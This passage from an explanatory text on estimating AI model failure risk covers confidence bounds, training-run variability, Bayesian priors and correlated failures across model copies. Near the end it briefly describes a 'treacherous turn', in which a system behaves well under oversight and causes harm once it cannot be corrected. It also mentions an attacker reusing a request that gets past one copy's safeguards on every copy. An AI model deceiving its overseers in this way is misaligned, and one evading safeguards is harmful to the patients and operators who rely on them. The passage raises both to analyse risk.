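A risk model usually has to estimate more than θ, for example how many patients are harmed in a year when a pharmacist catches some of the errors. Analysts often do this by *nested simulation*, the two-loop method that Unwin and colleagues used for the reactor weld. Here the outer loop draws a model, or its failure rate, from the current distribution, and the inner loop draws many inputs and outputs for that model.

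For an untested model from the mixed recipe, a simulation might run 10,000 passes of the outer loop, each with 1,000 uses. The outer loop draws a good model in about 9,000 passes, which average 0.01 failures each, and a bad model in about 1,000, which average ten. After the 500 clean tests, the outer loop has to draw from the posterior, so only about seven passes in 10,000 contain a bad model.

An analyst who summarised those passes by their 95th-percentile failure rate would report 0.00001, with no sign of the bad models. The report should therefore also give the probability of a bad model. The inner loop also adds noise. With 1,000 uses per pass, 99 percent of the good models show no failures, and the rest seem to fail at a rate of 0.001 or more, where 0.001 is already a hundred times their true rate. When θ is known for each draw, it is better to use it for statements about failure rates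 and to keep the inner loop for counts and consequences.

In *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, Jyrkama and Pandey (2015) criticise the way analysts use such simulations. They consider a pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through its 40-millimetre wall. When the crack starts varies widely, typically over decades. It then grows by about 5 millimetres a month, so it takes about eight months to get through. If the distributions of the starting time and growth rate are known, the probability of a leak within 60 years is a fixed number, 0.96. The only uncertainty about that number comes from running too few simulations.

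Jyrkama and Pandey then put the starting time in the outer loop, as though it were epistemic. Each pass had a fixed starting time, so the probability of a leak jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few months. At about 35 years, when the true probability is a little under one half, 5 and 95 percent bounds drawn from these passes would run from 0 to 1. When they put the crack's growth rate in the outer loop instead, the bounds were narrow, but the mean was the same. Both sets of bounds, which Jyrkama and Pandey call *sensitivity bounds*, show how strongly the result depends on whichever variable the analyst put in the outer loop. A reader could easily mistake either set for a statement of confidence in the probability of a leak.

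An analyst could make the same mistake with the pharmacy's first model, which failed with probability 0.018 on 2 percent of its notes and never on the others. If the analyst draws the note in the outer loop and the output in the inner loop, the results run from 0 to 0.018. This range describes differences between notes, not uncertainty about the model's θ, which is known to be 0.00036.

Jyrkama and Pandey accept nested simulation for what they call second-order problems, in which a distribution's parameter is itself uncertain. In their example, the shape of the starting-time distribution is known only roughly because it was estimated from limited data. The true probability of a leak is then unknown, and the bounds do express confidence in it. University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* likewise attributes the misleading results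 to arbitrary labels, not to the two loops themselves.

The deployed model is a second-order problem: each use fails by chance with probability θ, and θ itself is unknown. A model answers thousands of notes, and its share of failures converges to θ. The pipe's starting time is also a fixed fact once the crack has begun, but a pipe starts leaking only once, so nobody could observe the probability of a leak given the starting time as a frequency in that pipe. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, a volume on comparing models with tests, argues more generally that the quantity of interest has a true value, which is uncertain because the parameters behind it are, and that treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately lets an analyst say how confident to be in that quantity.

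The criticism is still useful for reporting results. The outer loop gives bounds on the deployed model's failure rate. The probability that the next use fails is a single number, the mean of the failure-rate distribution, and has no such bounds. A risk report that gives "0.001, with bounds of 0.00001 and 0.01" should specify whether these figures are for the failure rate or for the probability that the next use fails.

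Another objection is that ignorance should not be represented by a probability distribution at all. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, an informal web page, claims an emerging consensus that two-loop simulation is not enough for epistemic uncertainty. In their solution to an engineering challenge problem, Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) used intervals for most epistemic quantities and probabilities only for aleatory ones, which gives upper and lower limits on the distribution of the result. If the pharmacy knows only that θ lies between 0.00001 and 0.01, the expected number of failures in 1,000 uses is between 0.01 and 10.

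Intervals make sense when no evidence supports any particular distribution. Sister runs provide some evidence, since they show how often the recipe produces each failure rate. Test results also cannot narrow a bare interval through Bayes' rule. The interval allows the belief that θ is certainly 0.01, and somebody who starts with that belief will keep it after any number of clean tests.

### Choosing the best of several runs

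Developers often train several models and deploy the one that scores best. That model's score then overstates how good it is. Suppose ten models all have a failure rate θ of 0.001 and each answers 1,000 test notes. The chance that at least one has no failures is 99 percent, so the developer will almost certainly see a perfect record from a model that is no better than the other nine. Jordan saw the same effect when he split his test images in half.

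If the prior correctly describes the population of runs and the runs are independent, the winner's posterior depends only on its own tests, so the developer does not need to correct for having picked it by its score. For example, if the developer knows that every run of this recipe has θ = 0.001, a perfect record does not change the estimate. If the prior is too wide, however, picking the winner by its score makes the error worse. In the same example, Beta(0.5, 499.5) would put the winner's mean rate at 1 in 3,000, a third of the true value, and the developer has in effect searched for the run on which that error is largest. The simplest protection is to test the winner again on new notes and use only the raw failure share from the second test.

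The discarded runs also matter because they are evidence about the recipe. Suppose a developer keeps training until a model passes 300 tests without a failure. However many attempts it took, the model that passes has about a 0.5 percent chance of being bad if one run in ten is bad, and about a 31 percent chance if nine in ten are. A developer who discarded eight or nine models is more likely to be in the second situation, but this evidence is lost if the developer records only the model that passed.

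Selecting among trained models reduces the chance of deploying a bad one only if the selection score is related to dangerous failures. If accuracy is unrelated to them, the most accurate of ten models from the mixed recipe still has a 10 percent chance of being bad. If the developer instead tests each model 500 times for dangerous failures and picks the one with the fewest, the chosen model is very unlikely to be bad, because the ten usually include several good models.

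### Tests that do not resemble service

θ is an average over the operating profile, so tests drawn from a different profile measure something else. Suppose the bad model fails on half of all notes that contain a decimal point and almost never otherwise. Such notes make up 2 percent of the pharmacy's work, which gives θ = 0.01. The developer's test set came from another hospital, where only 0.2 percent of notes have a decimal point, so the bad model fails there at a rate of just 0.001.

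A bad model would pass all 500 of these tests with probability 0.61. Passing them lowers the chance that the deployed model is bad from 10 percent to 6.3 percent, but a developer who overlooked the mismatch between the tests and actual use would report 0.07 percent. The mean failure rate in service is about 64 in 100,000, roughly 37 times the 1.7 in 100,000 that this developer would calculate. If the test set had no decimal points, 500 clean tests would leave the chance of a bad model at 10 percent.

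When the developer knows how the profiles differ, it can correct for the differences by testing each kind of note separately and weighting the results by that kind's share in service. Even a rare kind then needs a large sample of its own. Differences that nobody has noticed are harder to correct for. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, call changes in the operating profile a major challenge for every safety argument based on field testing or past use. They think analysts could combine their method with other researchers' newer work, which treats such changes cautiously.

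### When only one run exists

A developer who has pretrained a model only once has no repeat runs from which to build a prior. Repeated fine-tuning and small models give only indirect evidence, so any prior based on them should be wider than the measured spread.

Priors meant to add no information are another common choice, but they can strongly affect the result. A uniform prior, for example, treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the pharmacy wants θ to be at most 0.001. The uniform prior gives this a probability of 0.1 percent before any tests and 95 percent after 3,000 tests without a failure. Nearly all of this increase depends on the assumption that unacceptable models are spread evenly between θ = 0.001 and θ = 1, so that tests would quickly catch most of them. If they were instead concentrated just above 0.001, about 5 percent of them would pass all 3,000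 tests, compared with about 32 percent of acceptable models, and passing would raise the probability that θ is at most 0.001 only to about 0.6 percent. Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn that uniform priors, and the similar Jeffreys prior, add such unjustified assumptions and can give dangerously optimistic results when failures are rare or absent.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is meant to avoid those assumptions. The assessor states only a few beliefs about θ that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic conclusion after updating on the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing it for safety-critical systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly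 Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) used it to find the lowest probability that a system's next m uses all succeed, given a run of earlier successes and good evidence that the system is very reliable.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution. The assessor divides the possible values of θ into ranges and gives each range i a probability p(i), without saying how the probability is distributed inside it. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses all succeed is at least the minimum of

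Σ p(i) · (1 − x(i))ⁿ⁺ᵐ / Σ p(i) · (1 − x(i))ⁿ,

where each x(i) can be any value in its range. In the worst case, all of a range's probability sits on a single failure rate. For ranges of low failure rates this is the top end, and for ranges of high ones it is the bottom end. In the range between them it is a critical value that depends on n and m.

A pharmacy might be 90 percent sure that θ is at most 0.00001 and unwilling to say anything about the other 10 percent. Before any tests, the worst case is a 10 percent chance that the model always fails. After 500 clean tests, that is no longer credible. The worst case is now that the other 10 percent was the chance of a model that fails about once in 480 uses. Such a model fails often enough to matter but would still pass 500 tests about a third of the time. The mean failure rate is then 8.9 in 100,000, about five times the 1.7 in 100,000 that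 the pharmacy would calculate if it knew that bad models have θ = 0.01.

In the conservative calculation, the contribution of bad models to the mean also shrinks more slowly with further clean tests. After n clean tests it is roughly proportional to 1/n, because the worst case moves to a lower failure rate as the tests accumulate. For the mixed recipe, it shrinks exponentially with n. After 3,000 clean tests, the conservative mean is 2.3 in 100,000, compared with 1.0 in 100,000 for the mixed recipe.

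The difference can change a decision. In the earlier example, the hospital would accept a model only if it was at least 95 percent sure that θ was below 0.002. With the mixed recipe's prior, 300 clean tests were more than enough. But a conservative assessor has to allow for the doubtful 10 percent having θ = 0.002, where a model passes 300 tests more often than not. The hospital would then be only 94.2 percent sure after 300 clean tests, and would need 376.

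Salako and Muhammad stress that how conservative a prior is depends on the claim being assessed. After 500 clean tests, the worst doubtful model fails about once in 480 uses if the pharmacy asks about the next use, but about once in 870 if it asks about the next 1,000. The worst prior for one claim may be mild for another, so an analyst has to work it out again for each claim. The assessor's beliefs are the stated probabilities, and the worst prior is a cautious way of filling in the rest, not a description of what anyone believes.

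Stating more beliefs makes the answer less pessimistic. Suppose the pharmacy can divide its doubtful 10 percent into 9 percent for rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and 1 percent for anything higher. The conservative mean after 500 clean tests then falls from 8.9 to 2.5 in 100,000. As the ranges become narrower and more numerous, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior. An assessor can therefore use narrower ranges when more sister runs are available.

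Zhao, Banks and colleagues apply the method to neural networks whose weights stay fixed in operation. Their main measure, the probability of failure per demand, is the share of the operating profile that the network classifies wrongly. For a model without sampling randomness, this is θ. They suggest that an assessor could state a partial belief as an upper limit on the mean of θ, a probability that θ is below some value, a probability that the network is perfect, or a minimum probability of passing a given number of tests. Tests and failure-free operation then increase the assessor's confidence.

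To justify the starting beliefs, they split a network's error into three parts. The first is unavoidable because the right answer is ambiguous. The second is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best network the chosen architecture allows. The third is the gap between that network and the one training actually produced, which includes the luck of the training run. Their framework relies on evidence from development, such as formal verification that small changes to an input do not change the output, to support confidence that the two avoidable parts are small. They explain how such evidence would enter the calculation, but do not establish that any particular activity justifies a figure like 90 percent. Sister runs could help because they show directly how often the recipe produces a model below a given failure rate.

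The method is conservative only about the prior. It still assumes that the tests come from the operating profile and are independent for a given θ. Zhao, Banks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers believed dependence between tests to have a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though they asked for further study. However, Salako and Muhammad cite later analyses by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conservative results. The pharmacy should therefore treat related notes as a group here too.

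## Which confidence bound applies to this model, and which to the next training run?

Even conservative Bayesian inference starts from some belief about θ, but a tester can calculate a *confidence bound* from the test results alone. The procedure sets the limit too low at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the true value of θ is. The 5 percent is the procedure's maximum error rate, not the probability that this particular model exceeds its limit, which would depend on a prior.

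The tester also has to decide whether the confidence bound applies to the deployed model's θ, the θ of a model not yet trained, or the recipe's mean, E[θ(W)]. The same test results can give a tight bound on one of these and a nearly uninformative one on another.

### The model in service

Suppose the deployed model passes n independent tests from its operating profile without a failure. The probability of such a record is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives the bound:

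θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.000998. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, the bound is close to 3/n when the number of tests, n, is large, which gives 0.001 here.

If r tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of θ at which r or fewer failures would occur 5 percent of the time. In 3,000 tests, one failure raises the bound to about 0.0016, and two raise it to 0.0021.

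A model whose θ equals the limit will pass only 5 percent of the time, so a developer should choose a limit well above the θ it expects the model to have. The good model in the running example (θ = 0.00001) passes all 3,000 tests with probability 0.97. Showing that its failure rate is below 0.00001 would take 300,000 tests without a failure, and the model would probably fail at least one.

The bound is valid for every fixed value of θ, so it applies to whichever model the training run produced, however much models from other runs differ. A developer who widens it "to allow for training randomness" is adding uncertainty about models the hospital does not have.

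Sister runs can still improve the estimate for this model by supplying a prior on its failure rate. For the mixed recipe, 3,000 tests without a failure lowered the mean failure rate under that prior to 1 in 100,000, a hundred times below the confidence bound of 1 in 1,000. The bound is higher because it is calculated without any assumptions about the recipe.

Other training runs affect the bound if the developer uses the test results to choose among the resulting models, because the chosen model's clean record may be luck. A developer who cannot retest that model on new notes can divide the 5 percent error probability equally among the candidates. With ten candidates, this raises the bound after 3,000 clean tests to 1 − 0.005^(1/3,000), or about 0.0018.

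*Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) makes the same adjustment for 120 simulated models. If a model stayed within its error threshold in all 1,000 random trials, the upper confidence bound on how often it would exceed the threshold was 0.37 percent when considering that model alone. The bound rose to 0.78 percent when the bounds for all 120 models had to hold together, even at a slightly lower confidence level.

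### The next training run

A claim about the next model depends mainly on how many training runs the developer has seen. Suppose the developer sets a standard in advance, such as passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and all R runs meet it. By the same algebra, with runs in place of tests, the share of future runs that would fail to meet the standard is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/R) at 95 percent confidence.

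| Training runs, all of which clear the bar | Upper limit on the share of future runs that would miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Without a prior, a developer who has trained once can therefore claim almost nothing about the next run, even after a million tests. These figures are limits, not estimates. If ten runs clear the bar and the eleventh misses it, the eleventh is the worst of the eleven. Before training began, each run was equally likely to be the worst, so the chance of this outcome was at most 1 in 11.

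Reactor engineers widely use a rule based on the table's fifth row. Let q be the 5 percent quantile of the run population, meaning the score that 95 percent of runs exceed. Each run has a 95 percent chance of scoring above q, so the chance that all R runs do is 0.95ᴿ. If they all do, even the worst score overstates q. The chance of this is 0.0510 with 58 runs and 0.0485 with 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs for which the worst score is a valid 95 percent lower bound on q. For failure rates, where high is bad, the highest of 59 is a 95 percent upper bound on the 95th percentile.

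Engineers call this a Wilks tolerance limit. It requires independent runs but no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and good fit with existing regulation.

The rule tends to overestimate the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on normally distributed results, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The worst of 59 results averaged 2.31. An analyst can get a closer estimate by doing more runs and discarding the most extreme results. The second-worst of 93 results is also a valid bound and averaged 2.12, and the fourth-worst of 153 averaged 1.99. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for their reactor-safety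 software. That may be reasonable for a simulation, but few developers could afford to train a large model 153 times.

### Acceptance rules that count runs

Platte and colleagues included a rule of this kind in their study of navigation in mines. Under the rule, an operator should deploy a model only if the 5 percent quantile of scores from repeated training runs is at least k times the score for random guessing. The operator chooses k to suit the application, and the team tried 5 and 10. For models reused years later, they added a limit on how often the model names a location that is no longer in service.

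The rule as written compares the estimated quantile with the threshold and leaves no margin for error in the estimate. Platte and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend at least 59 runs for a verdict with a proper bound. The missing margin did not affect their own verdicts from repeated runs, because each used at least 71 runs and even the worst run cleared the stricter threshold.

Training their network 59 times would take 22 GPU hours, compared with 11.2 for the 30 runs they consider enough for a rough estimate of the quantile. The whole study used 3,237 GPU hours. Language models need far more compute. Madaan and colleagues needed 15,000 GPU hours per run for a model with 7 billion weights, and at that rate 59 pretraining runs would take 885,000 GPU hours.

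A 5 percent quantile also gives little information about kinds of failure that affect fewer than 5 percent of runs, such as the rare weak runs in the mine study. With 59 runs, the estimated quantile is close to the fourth-worst score, so three bad runs barely change it. Platte and colleagues therefore want the individual scores published with the quantile. A developer needs 299 runs, or about 111 GPU hours for Platte and colleagues' network, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a kind of model that makes up 1 percent of runs.

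Developers can avoid estimating a quantile by counting the training runs that miss a bar. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) proposes a "recipe card" that gives this count and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of runs that miss. Before training starts, the developer fixes the bar, the acceptable share of misses, the confidence level and the number of runs. The card marks the claim that the share of misses is acceptable as "established" only if the bound is within the acceptable share. With no misses, this takes at least 22 runs for a 10 percent share at 90 percent confidence, 59 for 5 percent at 95 percent, and 459 for 1 percent at 99 percent.

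Good recipes can also fail this test. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, one recipe missed the bar in 3 of 59 runs, about 5 percent. It failed because the upper bound on its failure rate was 11 percent, just over the 10 percent allowed. More runs might settle such a case, but the developer can't keep adding them until the recipe passes, because each verdict adds another chance of error. Choi and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted error among the planned verdicts in advance.

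The count also applies only to the recipe that produced it. One procedure fine-tuned BERT-base to detect invented answers to questions, and none of its 59 runs missed the bar. When Choi and colleagues used the same procedure on dialogues, 20 of 29 runs missed it. A pharmacy whose developer adds new notes at each retraining should therefore be wary of a count from last year's data.

### Ten runs with clean records

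Suppose the developer trains ten models from one recipe and tests each on its own 3,000 notes. None fails. The developer pools the results as 30,000 clean tests and reports a limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/30,000) ≈ 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000.

This limit is valid for the average θ of those ten models, which is also the failure rate of a service that sends each request to one of the ten at random. It does not hold for each model separately. If nine of the models never failed and the tenth had θ = 0.001, the average would be 0.0001, and all ten would pass about 5 percent of the time. For any one model that the developer named before testing, the limit is still about 1 in 1,000, because only 3,000 of the tests were run on that model.

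The pooled limit does not apply to the eleventh run either. The developer has seen ten draws from the run population, not 30,000, so up to 26 percent of future runs could be of a kind that did not appear among the ten. A model with θ above 0.001 would fail the 3,000-note test at least 95 percent of the time. To allow for the models that would pass anyway, we divide 26 percent by 0.95 and find that up to about 27 percent of future runs could have θ above 0.001.

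The recipe's mean is even harder to bound. If 26 percent of runs could fail the test and nothing limits how often those models fail, then in the worst case they fail on every use, and the limit on E[θ(W)] is 0.26. A limit that high may be realistic, since 44 percent of the runs collapsed in one of the mine set-ups. If the developer has good reason to believe that no run can have θ above 0.01, the limit falls to 0.0026, still 26 times the pooled figure.

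This error could happen with the mixed recipe. About one in four developers who trained ten models from it would get ten good ones and see no failures in 30,000 tests. Each would report a limit of 1 in 10,000, although the recipe's mean failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The next run would still have a 10 percent chance of producing a model with a failure rate a hundred times the reported limit.

The usual interval for an average can fail in the same way. Its upper limit is the mean of the runs' failure shares plus a multiple of their standard deviation divided by √R. For the earlier five sister runs, one of which was bad, the 95 percent upper limit is about 0.0073. But five runs of the mixed recipe are all good 59 percent of the time, and then their shares hardly vary and the limit is far below the true mean. The interval works well only when there are enough runs to include the rare bad ones.

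Pooling trials across seeds is legitimate when the seeds do not change the model. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) combines five sets of 200 trials, each set with its own seed, into one Clopper–Pearson interval. The seeds control the test requests, their wording and the calls to the language models. Nothing is retrained, so all 1,000 trials test the same system. A reader who sees "five seeds" in a report needs to know whether the seeds changed the training or only the tests.

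### Mean or percentile?

Anyone enforcing a limit has to choose which figure to compare with it. The US nuclear regulator generally uses the mean. Drouin and colleagues explain that most of its acceptance guidelines refer to mean values, and that the mean partly reflects the uncertainty because it depends on the whole distribution. They caution that a single figure cannot convey everything in that distribution. In typical reactor studies, the mean lies around the 70th to 80th percentile.

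The mean is the right figure when harm is proportional to the number of failures and it doesn't matter which model causes them. An insurer that covers a thousand hospitals, each with its own run of the mixed recipe, can plan for 1,009 failures per million uses, because good and bad models offset each other. A single hospital can also use the mean to compare the expected harm from its model with that from a pharmacist working alone. The mean has to come from a distribution for θ, such as the posterior after testing, and a confidence bound can't replace it.

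An upper percentile is appropriate when every model must meet a limit, or when no number of good models can make up for the harm from a bad one. The hospital applies such a rule when it accepts a model only if it is at least 95 percent sure that θ is below 0.002. If the hospital has no prior it trusts, it can instead use the confidence bound on θ, which takes about 1,500 clean tests. For a service that retrains automatically, the corresponding figure is the limit on the share of training runs whose models fail the requirement.

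The mean of θ is sometimes a more cautious choice than a percentile. If only 1 percent of the mixed recipe's runs were bad, the mean would be 0.00011, eleven times the 95th percentile. A decision-maker who worries about rare bad runs should therefore look at both.

Choi and colleagues measured what happens when people use the mean to judge the next run. They trained 36 fine-tuning recipes 59 times each and set a bar of 70 percent accuracy, averaged over the two possible answers. The mean cleared the bar for 27 recipes, but 15 of those missed it in more than a tenth of their runs. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean left 11 recipes above the bar with all 59 runs, but 16 with only the first five, because small samples often contained no bad run and so had a small standard deviation. The recipe card approved none after five runs and nine after 59. The seeds also chose which examples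 each run trained on, so part of the variation came from the data. The bar was for ordinary accuracy, not rare, dangerous errors.

Some analysts combine differences between training runs and chance at each use into one interval, which has no clear meaning. Suppose an analyst repeatedly draws a model from the mixed recipe, simulates 1,000 uses of it and records the share that fail. The middle 95 percent of these shares run from 0 to 0.012. With 100 uses per model, the interval is 0 to 0.02, and with one use it is 0 to 0. The interval changes with the number of uses even though the recipe stays the same, so it cannot describe θ or the share of bad runs. It also doesn't help the analyst choose between testing the deployed model and training more models, which reduce different parts of the uncertainty.

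A tolerance limit avoids this by separating the share of runs it covers from the confidence in that coverage. In the statement "With 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of runs have θ below 0.002," the first percentage is the confidence and the second is the share of runs.

### What to report

Developers seldom publish enough to support either kind of claim. Choi and colleagues sampled 300 fine-tuned language models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and read the descriptions of the 296 that had them. Only three descriptions included results from more than one training run, and none stated how often a run fails. Two described the released model as the best of three seeds.

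A tester can report on a deployed model without knowing anything about other training runs. Only the developer knows how many runs there were, including those it discarded, so the developer has to supply that number. A hospital that tests every new model can reject the bad ones, but it still needs the number of runs to judge whether the training recipe is worth using and how many attempts to pay for. If a run fails the hospital's standard with probability β, it takes 1/(1 − β) runs on average to get a model that passes.

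For the ten clean runs, a report could read:

> We chose the deployed model before testing. It gave no wrong dose in 3,000 notes, which we drew at random from this hospital's work in March and ran at temperature 0.5 on the hospital's own server. With 95 percent confidence, its failure rate under these conditions is below 1 in 1,000. This limit no longer applies if the weights, the server set-up or the mix of notes changes. We ran the training recipe ten times, changing only the seed, and discarded no runs. We fixed the number of runs and the test in advance. Each of the ten models processed 3,000 notes without giving a wrong dose. With 95 percent confidence, at most 26 percent of future runs would produce a model that fails this test, so we will test every new model before use. We give no limit for the recipe's average failure rate, because ten runs are too few to rule out a rare run that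 produces a model with a very high failure rate.

If the developer had picked the deployed model after seeing the results, the limit for that model would be about 1 in 570 instead of 1 in 1,000. With only one training run, the limit for the next run would rise from 26 percent to 95 percent, but the limit for the deployed model would not change.

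## How does a fixed model change risk over many uses and many copies?

Suppose somebody estimates that running a certain AI system for one month has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That estimate alone does not determine the risk over five years. If each month carried an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of getting through all 60 months would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, which leaves about a 95 percent chance of catastrophe.

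But the 5 percent may reflect uncertainty about which system the training run produced. Perhaps 95 percent of runs produce a system that never causes a catastrophe, and the other 5 percent produce one that causes a catastrophe in its first month. The risk is then 5 percent whether the system is used for one month, five years or longer, and if the first month passes without a catastrophe, people can conclude that the system will never cause one.

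Other beliefs give results in between. If 4 percent of runs give a system that causes a catastrophe in its first month, and every other system has a constant risk of 1.04 percent a month, the first-month risk is again 5 percent, but the five-year risk is 49 percent. A monthly figure is therefore not enough to work out the long-run risk. Anyone planning to run the system for five years should estimate the five-year risk directly, or say how surviving the early months would change the estimate for the later ones.

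Multiplying 0.95 by itself is valid only if the months are independent, so that surviving one month does not change the chance of surviving the next. Independence does not depend on whether the uncertainty is aleatory (due to chance) or epistemic (due to ignorance). A fault that appears either when the operator first switches the system on or never is a chance event, but its risk does not compound. If a pharmacist knows that a model misreads 1 percent of all possible notes but not which ones, the uncertainty is epistemic, yet each new note carries its own 1 percent risk, and the chance of at least one error in 100 unrelated notes is 63 percent. Training randomness does not compound over the life of one model, because every use shares the result of the same random draw.

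### At least one failure in 1,000 uses

The mixed recipe from the running example has a mean failure rate of 0.001009. If a service trained a new model for every use, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses would be

1 − (1 − 0.001009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the service keeps one model throughout, the chance is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.11.

The expected number of failures is 1.009 whether a service keeps one model or keeps retraining. Keeping one model makes it less likely that any failures occur, but if any do, there are about nine on average, compared with 1.6 with retraining.

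| Uses | Chance of at least one failure, new model for every use | Chance of at least one failure, one model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 11% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

By 1,000 uses, a bad model has almost certainly failed. The right-hand column keeps rising after that because even a good model fails once in 100,000 uses. The risk would stop at 10 percent only if good models never failed.

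One model throughout gives the lower figure for any recipe, not only this one. The probability that a model with failure rate θ has no failures in n uses is (1 − θ)ⁿ. On a graph against θ, this curve falls steeply and then flattens, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. The average survival probability for a mixture of two models is a point on the line, while the survival probability at their average θ is a point on the curve below. Jensen's inequality extends this to every distribution of θ:

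E[(1 − θ)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[θ])ⁿ.

For the mixed recipe and 1,000 uses, the left side is 0.89 and the right side is 0.36. The two sides are equal only if n is 1 or every run has the same θ.

An analyst who replaces the unknown θ with its mean can therefore only overstate the chance of at least one failure. But if the harm comes from repeated failures, using the mean can understate the risk. The chance of five or more failures in 1,000 uses is 0.4 percent with a new model for every use, but 9.7 percent with one model throughout.

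### After a clean record

An untested model has an 11 percent chance of failing at least once in its first 1,000 uses. If it does not fail, the chance for the next 1,000 uses drops to 1 percent. The chance drops because the clean record, like a passed test, makes it very unlikely that the model is a bad one, not because the model has improved.

This reasoning assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. If bad models make mistakes only on a prescription form that the hospital will adopt next year, a clean record this year leaves the chance of a bad model at 10 percent, just as tests without decimal points did. People who work on AI safety worry about a version of this called a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while its operators can correct it and causes harm once they can't. A long clean record would then provide almost no evidence of safety, because such a system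 would have the same record as a harmless one.

Retraining also makes a clean record much less useful, because each newly trained model is a new random draw. If the pharmacy processes 12,000 notes a year, an untested model that stays in service all year has a 20 percent chance of at least one failure. If the pharmacy instead installs a newly trained model from the mixed recipe every month, the chance is 75 percent. The expected number of failures is about 12 in both cases.

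Testing removes most of this difference. If every model has to process 500 test notes without an error before it enters service, the yearly chance of a failure is 11 percent with one model and 12 percent with twelve. A pharmacy can therefore update its model often at little extra risk, as long as it repeats the tests each time and the test notes resemble its real ones.

### Many copies of one model

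Copying a model adds uses without adding new training runs. If an insurer covers a thousand hospitals that each process 1,000 notes, and each hospital's model comes from a separate run of the mixed recipe, the insurer can expect 1,009 failures in total, with a standard deviation of about 100. If all the hospitals use copies of one model, the expected total is still 1,009, but the standard deviation is about 3,000. The insurer then has a 90 percent chance of seeing about 10 failures and a 10 percent chance of seeing about 10,000. Covering more hospitals that use the same model would not reduce this uncertainty, because they would all have the same failure rate.

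The hospitals do gain one advantage from sharing a model, because they can learn from each other's records. If they pool their reports, they would detect a bad model within the first few hundred notes across the whole group, and everyone could stop using it. With separate models, a hospital with a bad one would have to discover that from its own notes.

An attacker who finds a disguised request that gets past one copy's safeguards can send it to all the others, and at temperature zero on the same server set-up it will work on every one. The uses are then no longer independent draws from an operating profile, so none of the calculations above apply.

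### When two copies must both fail

Some safety arguments depend on two components not failing together. Suppose one copy of the pharmacy's model reads the doctor's note and another reads the nurse's record of the same order, and a patient comes to harm only if both get the dose wrong. Assume for now that a hard note is no more likely than an easy one to come with a hard record. For a given set of weights, both copies fail with probability θ². Averaged over the mixed recipe, this is

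E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.00001² + 0.1 × 0.01² ≈ 0.000010,

or 10 in a million. An analyst who simply squared the mean failure rate would get 1.0 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 9.8.

The gap equals the variance of θ, because E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ). *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) uses the same identity for pairs of reactor components, along with Jensen's inequality. Both θ² and (1 − θ)ⁿ are convex, so sharing one set of weights raises the probability that everything fails and the probability that nothing does.

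Nuclear analysts call this effect the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. Drouin and colleagues credit the description to a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, *Pitfalls in risk calculations*. The effect arises because analysts pool the scarce records of similar valves and use one estimate for all of them. If that estimate is too low, it is too low for every valve. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, two parallel valves each have a mean failure probability of 0.0015, and the system fails only if neither opens. Multiplying the means gives a system failure probability of 2.3 in a million, but the correct mean is 6.0 in a million.

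They recommend drawing one failure rate in each pass of a simulation and using it for every component in the group. They also warn about discarding combinations of failures whose calculated frequency is below some cut-off, such as one in a billion years, as analysts often do. Analysts who ignore the correlation may discard combinations that belong above the cut-off.

The effect on a whole plant is often small. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from a power-industry research institute, reports increases of less than 10 percent in the estimated frequency of reactor-core damage in several plant models. Most accident sequences in those models did not depend on several similar components failing together. For accidents that did, such as two valves rupturing at once, the effect could be significant. A safeguard made of several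 copies of one AI model is more like the pair of valves than the whole plant.

Additional copies make the error larger. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, measure it by the ratio

E[θⁿ] / (E[θ])ⁿ

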